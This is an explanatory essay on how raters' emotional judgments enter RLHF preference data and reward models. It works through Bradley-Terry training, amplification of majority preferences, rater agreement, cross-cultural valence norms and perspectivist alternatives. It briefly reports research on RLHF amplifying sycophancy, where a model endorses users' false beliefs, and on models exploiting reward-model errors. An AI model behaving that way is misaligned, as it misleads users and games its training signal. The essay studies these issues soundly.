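# Whose feelings define valence in preference and reward data

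## Valence, preference labels and reward models

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their manner from human judgments. A company pays or asks people, called raters, to compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers then train the model to produce more replies like the ones raters prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many of the judgments concern practical matters such as accuracy, but raters also react to tone and can find a reply warm, cold, rude or comforting. Those reactions become part of the training data, and the resulting model answers millions of people who had no part in the ratings.

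Suppose a user writes that their mother died on Tuesday and that the house is very quiet now. One candidate reply begins "Oh, I am so, so sorry, my heart is breaking for you", continues for three paragraphs about love that never ends, and ends by praising the user's strength. The other is short: "I'm sorry about your mother. Nothing has to happen today. If you'd like to tell me about her, please do." Some people would find the long reply suffocating, and others would find the short one cold. At this stage, a rater working through a queue, rather than the user, chooses the better reply, and that rater may have buried a parent last month or never been to a funeral.

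### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe feelings with two quantities, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels or seems. Arousal is how activated or calm a feeling is, regardless of whether it is pleasant. In 1980 James Russell proposed a model that places every emotion on a plane, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one. Excitement is at the upper right (pleasant, activated), contentment at the lower right (pleasant, calm), tension at the upper left and sadness at the lower left. *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting* describes the centre of the plane as a neutral state. Some researchers add a smaller third dimension, dominance, which is how much in control a person feels.

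The choice of axes can change what "positive" means. *There is no happiness in positive affect* compares Russell's model with a later version that rotates the axes by 45 degrees. In that version, "positive affect" runs from excited to sluggish, and "negative affect" from distressed to relaxed. Both versions describe the same plane, but calm contentment falls in the middle of the later version's positive scale because it is both pleasant and inactive. Scoring replies for positive affect in this sense therefore favours excited replies over calmly contented ones.

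Both replies to the grieving user are kind. They differ more in arousal than in valence, so a rater who picks the effusive one may prefer its higher arousal without thinking it kinder. People vary in this preference, and psychologists call the feelings a person would like to have "ideal affect". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sentiment analysis software may give the same positive score to a measured therapeutic reply and an instantly validating one, although the two differ in how soon the validation comes, how strong it is and how much of the reply it fills.

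### Four things a label may record

When a rater attaches an emotional judgment to a text, the label may record what the writer felt, what the rater thinks the writer felt, what the rater feels on reading, or what the rater thinks it proper to feel. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, separates the first three with an example in which Sara writes a tweet and Li reads it. A computer system could target what Sara feels, what Li thinks Sara feels, or what Li feels on reading. Mohammad notes that researchers most often misuse the first of these targets.

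Few datasets include the writer's own feeling, which only the writer can report. *CAREBench* (2026) is an exception. Its participants described a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally and rated their own emotions. For 500 of the stories, five outside readers then rated the writers' emotions in the same way, using only the text. The dataset therefore separates readers' estimates of a feeling from the writer's own report of it.

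A writer and a reader can feel differently about the same sentence. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example of the news headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". A professional journalist may write it without emotion, but Italian and French readers will react to it differently from each other. Buechel and Hahn had raters score about 10,000 English sentences for valence, arousal and dominance, once for the writer's emotion and once for the reader's, with five raters per sentence for each. On valence, an individual rater's scores correlated with the pooled scores at 0.70 for the writer's emotion and 0.74 for the reader's.

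Buechel and Hahn asked raters what emotion a sentence would evoke in an average reader, not how they felt themselves. They chose this question partly because its more objective answer made it easier to exclude careless raters. The raters therefore agreed about how people in general react, which doesn't show that they felt the same way themselves. A French football fan, for example, could judge the average reader's reaction correctly while feeling something quite different.

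The remaining possibility, what it is proper to feel, comes from sociology. Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rules" in 1979 for the shared norms that govern emotion in a given situation. In its summary of her book on the subject, the University of California Press describes people using these rules as guidance when they try to close the gap between what they feel and what they "ought" to feel. Many such rules govern condolences. A rater may privately find the effusive reply embarrassing and still choose it, because that is how people talk to the bereaved where the rater grew up.

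Three raters can choose an effusive reply for unrelated reasons, yet their entries in the dataset will be identical. One may guess from the user's message that the user wants comforting, another may feel moved, and the third may apply a rule about funerals.

### How feeling enters through the word "helpful"

The companies and researchers who build preference datasets ask raters which reply is better or more helpful, and rarely ask about any of this. A preference label records only that a rater judged one reply better than another, or gave a reply a score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Given the message about the dead mother, these raters could easily choose different replies. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean actionable would find little use in either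 reply, and might prefer a third with a checklist for registering the death.

The standard question leaves little room for feeling, as a recent experiment shows. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three raters decide which reply was more helpful in each of 1,000 pairs from a widely used dataset of helpfulness judgments. After each choice, the rater picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. A rater who found one reply kinder had to record that as "more helpful" or "other".

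In the same experiment, raters had to uncover blurred text with the mouse, so de Langis and colleagues could see which words they skipped. Raters skipped more of the reply they rejected, mostly towards its end, and often seemed to decide partway through. If people read condolences in the same way, the first sentence of the effusive reply affects their choice much more than its third paragraph.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a finished preference dataset typically contains the prompt, the two replies and the winner, often with a timestamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. It usually lacks direct measures of rater state (mood, attention and strain at the moment of judging).

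### From labels to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that engineers have already tuned on example conversations. They then collect preference labels, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to give any reply a score. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to message $x$. Scores have to connect to choices somehow, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

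$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In symbols, the engineers maximise the sum of $\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all labels. Take a single pair that many raters have judged, with a share $p$ preferring the first reply. The best fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, so the gap comes out as

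$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the last stage the chat model practises writing replies, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores. Left alone, this process goes wrong. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring replies that exploit the reward model's errors. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

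$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the chat model's probabilities over replies, KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

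Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. When there are only two replies, the trained model's odds of giving the first reply equal the starting odds times $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that engineers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent on the odds is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer a reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal model gives that reply 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that needs no separate reward model.

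Training a reward model on preference labels assumes that the labels measure something worth learning. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the method assumes that every rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many answers recovers the true signal despite disagreement. They accept this as a fair approximation when one reply is plainly better than the other. These assumptions are harder to defend when the replies are condolences.

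### A worked example of pool composition

The following numbers are invented. Two groups of people judge the replies to the grieving user. In group A, 80% of choices go to the effusive reply, and in group B only 30% do. A company hires a rater pool (all the raters whose judgments go into one dataset) that is 70% A and 30% B. The pooled preference for the effusive reply is then

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

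and the reward gap is $\ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. Let the starting model give each reply half of the time, and set the penalty strength $\beta$ to 0.2, which is milder than the usual settings. The odds become $(0.65/0.35)^5$, or about 22 to 1, and the trained model gives the effusive reply about 96% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other pools and for a weaker penalty.

| Pool (A/B) | Pooled preference for effusive | Reward gap | Effusive replies after training, β = 0.2 | Same, β = 0.1 |
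|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50/50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 73% | 88% |
| 30/70 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 27% | 12% |

Between the rows, only the company's hiring changed, not anyone's feelings, and that moved the model from nearly always effusive to mostly restrained. Near the tipping point, where group A makes up 40% of the pool, small changes in hiring have large effects. Raising A's share from 35% to 45% raises the effusive share from 38% to 62%. Group B also has less influence than its share of the pool would suggest. In the 70/30 pool, 35% of all choices went to the restrained reply, but the trained model gives it about 4% of the time.

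Some engineers instead have the chat model draft several replies and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one to send, a method known as best-of-N. In this idealised example, the size of the majority would then no longer matter. If the starting model is equally likely to write an effusive or a restrained reply, and it writes five drafts, the user gets an effusive reply unless all five are restrained. That happens 97% of the time with both the 50/50 pool and the 70/30 pool.

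*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the case where $\beta$ is 0.1 and a reply with over 70% support ends up with over 99% of the output. But it also notes that real reward models often estimate people's preferences poorly, and that $\beta$ may then be a useful correction. Because real training is messier than the formula, the percentages in the table are best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the output, with the size of the effect uncertain.

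The direction of the effect is better supported. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a different trait, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but their central theorem applies to any trait of a reply. Training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's replies, the trait correlates positively with the exponential weight $e^{r/\beta}$. Optimisation can only enlarge a tilt already in the reward, so in preference-based training they trace the tilt to the labels. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the effusive reply once in a thousand times, training on the 70/30 pool with $\beta$ at 0.2 raises the rate only to about 2%.

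### Measuring agreement between raters

The reward gap of 0.62 does not reveal that there were two groups. A pool of identical raters, each of whom leans 65 to 35 towards the effusive reply, would produce exactly the same number. One might hope that a check on agreement would expose the difference, and the check that researchers commonly use is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

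$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that raters actually show and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and 0 is what chance would give.

In Krippendorff's smallest example, two raters, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0s and 1s. They match on six items, but 14 of their 20 answers are 0s, and people who mostly answer 0 will often match by chance. The observed disagreement is 4 items in 10, or 0.40. Pairing the 20 answers at random would give an expected disagreement of $2 \times 14 \times 6 / (20 \times 19) = 0.44$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.40/0.44$, or 0.095 using unrounded values, so Meg and Owen agree only slightly more than chance would predict. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 and discard data below 0.667.

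Preference labels fall well short of that standard. De Langis and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.25 on their helpfulness pairs. For a two-way choice that splits evenly, this means that two raters agree about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their raters matched the dataset's original labels in 59% of cases. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports better agreement that still misses the standard, with an alpha of 0.571 for a single rater's grade on a five-step scale and two raters picking the same winner 72.1% of the time. Averaging over a panel raised reliability to 0.802 on a related measure. A panel average is more stable than one person's opinion, but it still depends on who is on the panel, and averaging does not correct the imbalance if 70% of the raters come from one group.

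Alpha does not distinguish the two pools in the invented case either. Two raters drawn at random from the mixed pool agree on the grieving user's replies with probability $0.65^2 + 0.35^2$, or 54.5%, and so do two raters from the uniform pool. Because alpha treats raters as interchangeable, it shows that they disagree but not whether they belong to groups with settled and opposite tastes, are all mildly undecided, or are guessing. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know who gave which label, and preferably to ask the same people again.

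There are five views on whose feelings a model should learn from. The first is that pooled ratings capture a shared sense of good and bad. The second, perspectivism, is that disagreement between raters is useful information, so their feelings should be kept separate. The third, more sceptical view is that many labels record no stable feeling, only non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. The fourth is that experts and written principles should decide, and the fifth is that the user who receives the reply should. The choice depends partly on values and partly on four questions of fact: how far emotional judgments differ between cultures, how much of the disagreement demographics explain, how hiring and working conditions shape the labels, and how much of this carries over into trained models.

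## The view that pooled ratings capture a shared sense of good and bad

A company that trains one chat model for everyone has to choose a default manner, because the model often knows nothing about the person writing to it. Pooling the judgments of many raters looks fairer than the alternative, which is to rely on a few people, probably the company's own staff. It also looks more accurate, provided that people broadly agree about what is pleasant. One rater may dislike exclamation marks and another may have slept badly, but in a large pool such differences should cancel out and leave the judgments people share. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, likewise hold that a chatbot with no context about its user needs grounding in human consensus, though they add that it should express uncertainty where appropriate.

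There is good evidence that a shared part exists. Most of it comes from ratings of single words.

### Osgood's cross-cultural studies

The psychologist Charles Osgood measured the feelings attached to a concept with the semantic differential, a set of rating scales between opposite adjectives such as "nice" and "awful". American ratings varied along three main dimensions: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (lively or quiet). Evaluation is close to valence, and Activity to arousal. Osgood, May and Miron presented evidence in *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (1975) that the same dimensions appear in other cultures.

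*Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) describes the project's method. People in 21 communities supplied adjectives for 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder, and paired each adjective with an opposite. This gave each community its own 50 scales, rather than translations of English ones, and 200 local teenage boys rated the concepts on them. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for scales that rise and fall together, on all 1,050 scales at once. They found the same three dimensions, and every community had scales belonging to each.

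People in all these places sorted things into good and bad. To find out whether they sorted the same things the same way, Osgood's team compiled an atlas of 620 concepts, with 40 boys rating each concept in each culture. The project's data were later lost, but in 1978 Heise had bought a printout covering 17 of the cultures. In these data, the Evaluation scores of any two cultures correlated at between 0.51 and 0.90, except for one pair at 0.38. Activity scores agreed much less, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.80. The typical distance between two cultures' feelings about a concept was a little over one step on a seven-point scale. When Heise shuffled each culture's scores among the concepts, the distances grew, as one would expect if the cultures had many feelings in common. Heise suggests that feelings have a largely shared core, in which war is bad and mothers are good.

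The atlas records how teenage boys in the mid-twentieth century reacted, on average, to concepts presented without context. It also has gaps where disagreement was likely. Researchers left out some concepts that were too inflammatory to present locally, and seven of the societies never rated "homosexual".

### How researchers build word norms

Modern lists of this kind, called norms or lexicons, give each word an average score for valence, arousal and dominance. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) recruited 1,827 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rater earned 75 cents for scoring a list of about 350 words on one dimension, rating "how you felt while reading each word" from 1 to 9. Most words received 18 to 30 ratings per dimension.

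To check such scores, researchers usually compute split-half reliability. They divide the raters of each word at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across all the words. Warriner and colleagues obtained 0.914 for valence and 0.689 for arousal. These figures describe averages, and averages can be stable even when individuals agree weakly. If the scores of two individual raters correlate at $\rho$, then two independent averages of $n$ raters each should correlate at

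$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between individual raters is 0.35, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.92. If the correlation is just 0.10, the reliability is still 0.69. The best argument for a large pool is that it can extract a dependable signal from people who hardly seem to agree.

Some of the reliability comes from cleaning the data. Warriner and colleagues found that in 9% of cases a rater's scores ran opposite to the average, with words like "jail" marked as very happy. They reversed those scores and discarded raters whose scores still correlated with the average at less than 0.10. Most of these people had probably misread the scale, which ran from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy. But the same rule would also reverse or discard the scores of a rater with truly unusual feelings.

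Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, used a different task for the first National Research Council Canada (NRC) lexicon. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most and the least positive. Each of about 20,000 words appeared in eight such sets, with at least six raters per set, and reliability rose to 0.95 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. But on the words the two lists share, Mohammad's scores correlate with those of Warriner and colleagues at only 0.81 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. Given the two reliabilities, the valence correlation would have been at least 0.93 if the lists differed only by noise. The studies used different formats and rater pools, and they also gave raters different instructions. Warriner and colleagues asked for the rater's own feeling, while Mohammad asked for the feeling that people associate with the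 word.

*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extends the earlier list to 55,001 words and phrases, with about eight raters for each, and reports split-half reliabilities of 0.99 for valence and 0.98 for arousal. The instructions told raters to choose the option "that most English speakers will agree with". Mohammad answered about 2% of the questions in advance and dropped any rater who matched fewer than 80% of those answers. Both steps favour common answers, so the high reliabilities partly reflect how well raters can predict one another. About 95% of the raters lived in the United States. Mohammad cautions that the scores are common perceptions and not "correct" answers, and that raters on Mechanical Turk do not represent even the American population.

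Researchers also disagree about whether valence, arousal and dominance are the right dimensions. *Ousiometrics* (2021) reanalyses the first NRC lexicon and argues that power, danger and structure describe it better.

### Agreement between languages

Researchers have built similar lists in many languages, so they can compare ratings from pools of people who live in different countries and have different native languages. Warriner and colleagues report such comparisons, as do *Affective Meaning, Concreteness, and Subjective Frequency Norms for Indonesian Words*, *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)* for Polish, and *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender*.

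| Lists compared | Valence | Arousal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English and Spanish | 0.92 | 0.69 | Warriner and colleagues |
| US English and Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.64 | Warriner and colleagues |
| US English and Dutch | 0.85 | 0.58 | Warriner and colleagues |
| US English and Indonesian | 0.85 | 0.58 | *Affective Meaning, Concreteness, and Subjective Frequency Norms for Indonesian Words* |
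| German and Polish | 0.85 | 0.55 | *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)* |
| US English and Finnish | 0.93 | 0.67 | *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender* |

The valence figures are high and support the idea of a shared sense of good and bad about as well as word ratings can. The arousal figures are clearly lower in every row. The Finnish project also compared its scores with an earlier list that had 54 nouns in common. Valence correlated at 0.99 but arousal at only 0.23, which is not distinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

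Noise explains part of the gap, because unreliable ratings limit how strongly two lists can correlate. The American arousal scores have a reliability of 0.689, so their correlation with even a perfectly reliable list in another language could reach at most about 0.83 (the square root of 0.689). For valence the ceiling is about 0.96. The correlations with the Dutch list fall below both ceilings, and by more for arousal, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. The two replies to the grieving user differ mainly in arousal, so evidence that people agree about valence does little to show which reply they would want.

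Warriner and colleagues conclude from correlations like these that researchers may use English scores for languages without good lists, and that this is safer for valence than for arousal. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) uses the NRC lexicon this way to compare posts on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, giving each Chinese word the score of its English counterpart. The method can detect that Chinese users choose different words, but it relies on the assumption that a word feels the same in both languages.

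### Agreement about what to do

Choosing between two courses of action is closer to a rater's work than scoring a word. In a study of such choices released in February 2026, Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions, one of which expressed empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness. Ten raters per request said which action was preferable overall, and 550 raters gave about 23,000 judgments in total. Some answers were close to unanimous. For example, 90% of raters advised a manager who was terrified of layoffs to hide this fear from an equally frightened team.

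The demographic groups chose the trait-expressing action at similar rates. For empathy, the rate was 42% among American raters, English raters and raters from elsewhere. The largest gap between American and English raters was on emotion regulation, at 46% and 50% respectively. Men and women were within two percentage points on every trait. Age made slightly more difference. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% in the older groups.

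These results fit the pooling view, but they come from a narrow range of people. Raters from the United States and England supplied about 93% of the judgments, and all other nationalities are combined into a single category. Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend repeating the work with a broader pool of raters.

The design also favours agreement. A language model drafted the requests and was instructed to make one action clearly preferable in some cases and leave others balanced, which by itself would draw different groups towards similar overall rates. Groups can also have similar average rates over hundreds of requests while disagreeing about particular situations. Two groups that each pick the empathetic action 42% of the time could in principle pick opposite actions in 84% of cases, though nothing so extreme is likely here.

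### What averaging removes

The claim that quirks cancel is correct under conditions that can be stated exactly. Let $\mu$ be the average feeling about a reply among the people who will use the model, and let rater $i$ give the score

$$x_i = \mu + b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the pool's lean, the difference between the average feeling in the population from which the company hires and the average among users. The term $e_i$ is the rater's own departure from the hiring population's average. If these departures are independent, with a mean of zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ raters is

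$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x} - \mu)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding raters reduces the error from individual differences but not the error from a bias the raters share. In the norms of Warriner and colleagues, valence ratings of the same word had a typical standard deviation of 1.68 points. Suppose raters with this spread share a half-point bias towards effusive replies. The typical error of their average rating would be 0.63 points with 20 raters and 0.50 with 2,000, and adding more raters would not bring it below 0.50.

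Independence between raters also matters. If any two raters' departures correlate at 0.1, perhaps because all the raters read the same instructions, the variance of the average cannot fall below a tenth of $\sigma^2$, however large the pool is.

Split-half reliability cannot reveal the pool's lean, because both halves come from the same pool and lean the same way. Buying more labels from that pool cannot reveal it either. In the invented example of the grieving user, extra labels from the 70/30 pool would only measure its 65% preference for the effusive reply more precisely. If only 30% of users belong to group A, the right figure is 45%, so the company has a precise estimate that shows majority support for a reply only a minority of its users prefer.

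If the target is the pool's own average, there is no lean and averaging works perfectly, but the company has in effect decided that the raters' feelings are the ones that count.

### What a high correlation can hide

Reliability within one pool can't reveal a bias its raters share, so supporters of pooling may point to the high correlations between pools. But correlation ignores differences in level. If one group scores every word exactly one point lower than another, the two groups' scores still correlate at 1. A small offset appears in the data of Warriner and colleagues, where men's valence ratings averaged 5.13 and women's 5.00. Correlation also ignores how widely people spread their answers. In a Philippine experiment, *The Use of the Semantic Differential in Cross Cultural Research* found raters more willing to express evaluations on a Tagalog form than on an English one.

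Constant offsets are harmless in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. But they cause problems when raters score replies one at a time and engineers treat some fixed score as good enough.

Reversals are more serious. Take two groups whose scores match exactly, except that on a share $f$ of the items one group's scores are flipped around the average. If the flipped items are otherwise typical of the list, the correlation is

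$$r = (1 - f) - f = 1 - 2f$$

A correlation of 0.85 is compatible with complete reversal on 7.5% of the items, or 75 words in every 1,000. Real disagreements are rarely complete reversals, but they do cluster around certain subjects. Heise found that Iran and Yugoslavia differed by at least 2.5 points on the Evaluation scale, which runs from −3 to 3, for a short list of concepts that included God, prayer and religion. Those concepts are a tiny part of the atlas, but they come up often in conversations about a death. Gender differences in the American norms were also few, and mainly involved words about sex, violence and other taboo subjects.

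Word lists also make agreement look easy because they range from "murder" to "happiness". A rater comparing two chat replies usually faces a much smaller difference, since both are likely to be polite. If two groups' ratings correlate at 0.90 over a full list, and their disagreements stay the same size when the items are narrowed to a quarter of their original spread, the correlation drops to about 0.46. Similarly, individual raters in the data of Warriner and colleagues agree most about very pleasant and very unpleasant words and least about those in between.

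## The view that raters' feelings differ and should be kept apart

Averaging ratings is the right way to handle errors caused by inattention. It is harder to defend when a sizeable share of raters find a condolence suffocating and would feel the same if asked again the next day. Perspectivists want researchers to record and preserve this kind of disagreement.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early version of this case with medical sentences, where one might expect right answers. Raters named the relation each sentence expressed between two marked terms. They all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but split over one explaining that, when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty took the split as a measure of the sentence's vagueness. They also found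 that stricter guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, because raters had to make choices they might not believe in.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one side can be right. She uses "human label variation" when several answers are plausible, and "error" for mistakes such as those caused by inattention. On this view, a rater who prefers an effusive condolence message and another who prefers a short one may both be correct.

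Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two degrees of perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. The weak form collects many labels for each item and then reduces them to one, while the strong form keeps all of them through training and testing. After reviewing 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) side with the strong form in *The Consensus Trap*. They regard the single "true" label as a choice about governance, not a technical necessity.

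Much of the argument is about who gets outvoted, because a majority vote repeatedly overrules the same people, whereas random errors affect everyone. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly young people who do paid labelling online. Suppose five raters drawn at random from a pool vote on each item, and one group in the pool always disagrees with the rest. If that group makes up 30% of the pool, it will have a majority on only 16% of the items. If it makes up 10%, it will have a majority on less than 1%.

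Majority labels can also make a system look better than it is. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a classifier of toxic online comments that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for labels from people outside the majority.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote also discards how much people care. Suppose 60% of raters find reply A slightly better than reply B, and 40% find it much worse. The table gives the value of each reply to each group on a scale from 0 to 1.

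| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Three in five users find A marginally nicer than B and the other two hate A, so A wins the vote by 60 to 40, although B is far better on average. The Bradley-Terry model turns that vote into a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in A's favour. If the starting model gives each reply half of the time and the penalty strength is 0.1, the trained model gives all users A about 98% of the time.

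*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more practical case. A company trains a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which replies they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so poorer students miss information they badly need, while most users are spared only a small annoyance.

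Counting intensity, as the table does, requires assuming that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, and no vote can establish that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Votes do carry some information about intensity if people choose less consistently between replies they value almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number, here called $k$, sets how reliably people pick the reply they value more. If $k$ is 5, the larger group, who only slightly prefer A, pick it just 62% of the time, while the others pick B more than 99% of the time, so B wins with 62% of all choices. When $k$ is above about 16, the larger group picks A consistently enough for A to win again.

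Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value that the trained model delivers. Always giving A in the example yields a ratio of about 1.6. They prove that no training method can guarantee a ratio below about $k/2$ if each person supplies only one comparison. The worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about $k$, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when engineers also keep the model close to its starting point. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, reaches the $k/2$ limit. But if raters in the example always pick the reply they prefer, A beats B head to head, so Nash learning also chooses A.

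### Preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out exactly how ordinary training combines mixed groups. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, they prove, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule known from the theory of voting. For a set of $n$ replies, one can write the count as

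$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average probability that a rater prefers reply $a$ to another reply in the set. With only two replies, it amounts to a majority vote. With more, the ranking of A and B depends on the other replies in the set.

If we add a reply C, a stiff formal note that every rater values at 0.5, the larger group ranks the replies A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. Raters choose A over each of the other replies 60% of the time, so its count is 0.60. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its count is $(0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70$. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though most raters prefer A to B. A different third reply, which the larger group ranked between A and B and the smaller group ranked last, would instead widen A's lead. The condolence the model learns to give can therefore depend on which drafts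 engineers happen to include.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the larger group pretends to prefer the formal note to B, B's count drops to 0.40 and A comes first.

Strong feelings count under this rule, but only through rank. The rule uses only each reply's position among all the others in a rater's ranking, so the gap between "slightly worse" and "unbearable" matters only if other replies fall between them. Under mild conditions, the method still gets the order of the averages right when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply. Supporters of pooling have roughly this situation in mind. The method fails when one reply divides people and the other does not, as in the table. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of the averages from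 comparisons alone, however many it receives, so raters have to provide other information as well.

### Keeping the shares of a vote

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in what they need to know about raters.

| Method | What it does | What it needs to know about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Trains on the share of raters who chose each reply | Several labels per item, but no identities |
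| Estimated margins | Widens the score gap where people would probably agree | Nothing beyond the original label, because a language model guesses the rest |
| One head per rater | Predicts each rater's label separately | An identifier and many labels for each rater |
| Jury learning | Predicts the verdict of a chosen panel | Identifiers, plus any trait used to fill seats |
| Distributional rewards | Gives each reply a spread of scores | No identities, but more than votes to fix the scale |
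| Worst-off group | Maximises the reward of the least satisfied group | Group membership, or enough choices to infer it |

Soft labels are the simplest change. If three of five raters choose A, a majority label records A as the winner, and the reward model trains as though everyone had chosen it. A soft label records the share who chose A, 0.6, and training pulls the predicted probability towards that share. *Venire* (2024), a paper on content moderation, notes that methods for predicting disagreement directly need several labels per item but no rater identifiers.

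This keeps the data from recording a narrow majority as an overwhelming one, but it doesn't account for how strongly raters feel. The 98% figure above already assumes that the reward model learned the exact 60–40 split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement can only shrink the gap between two scores.

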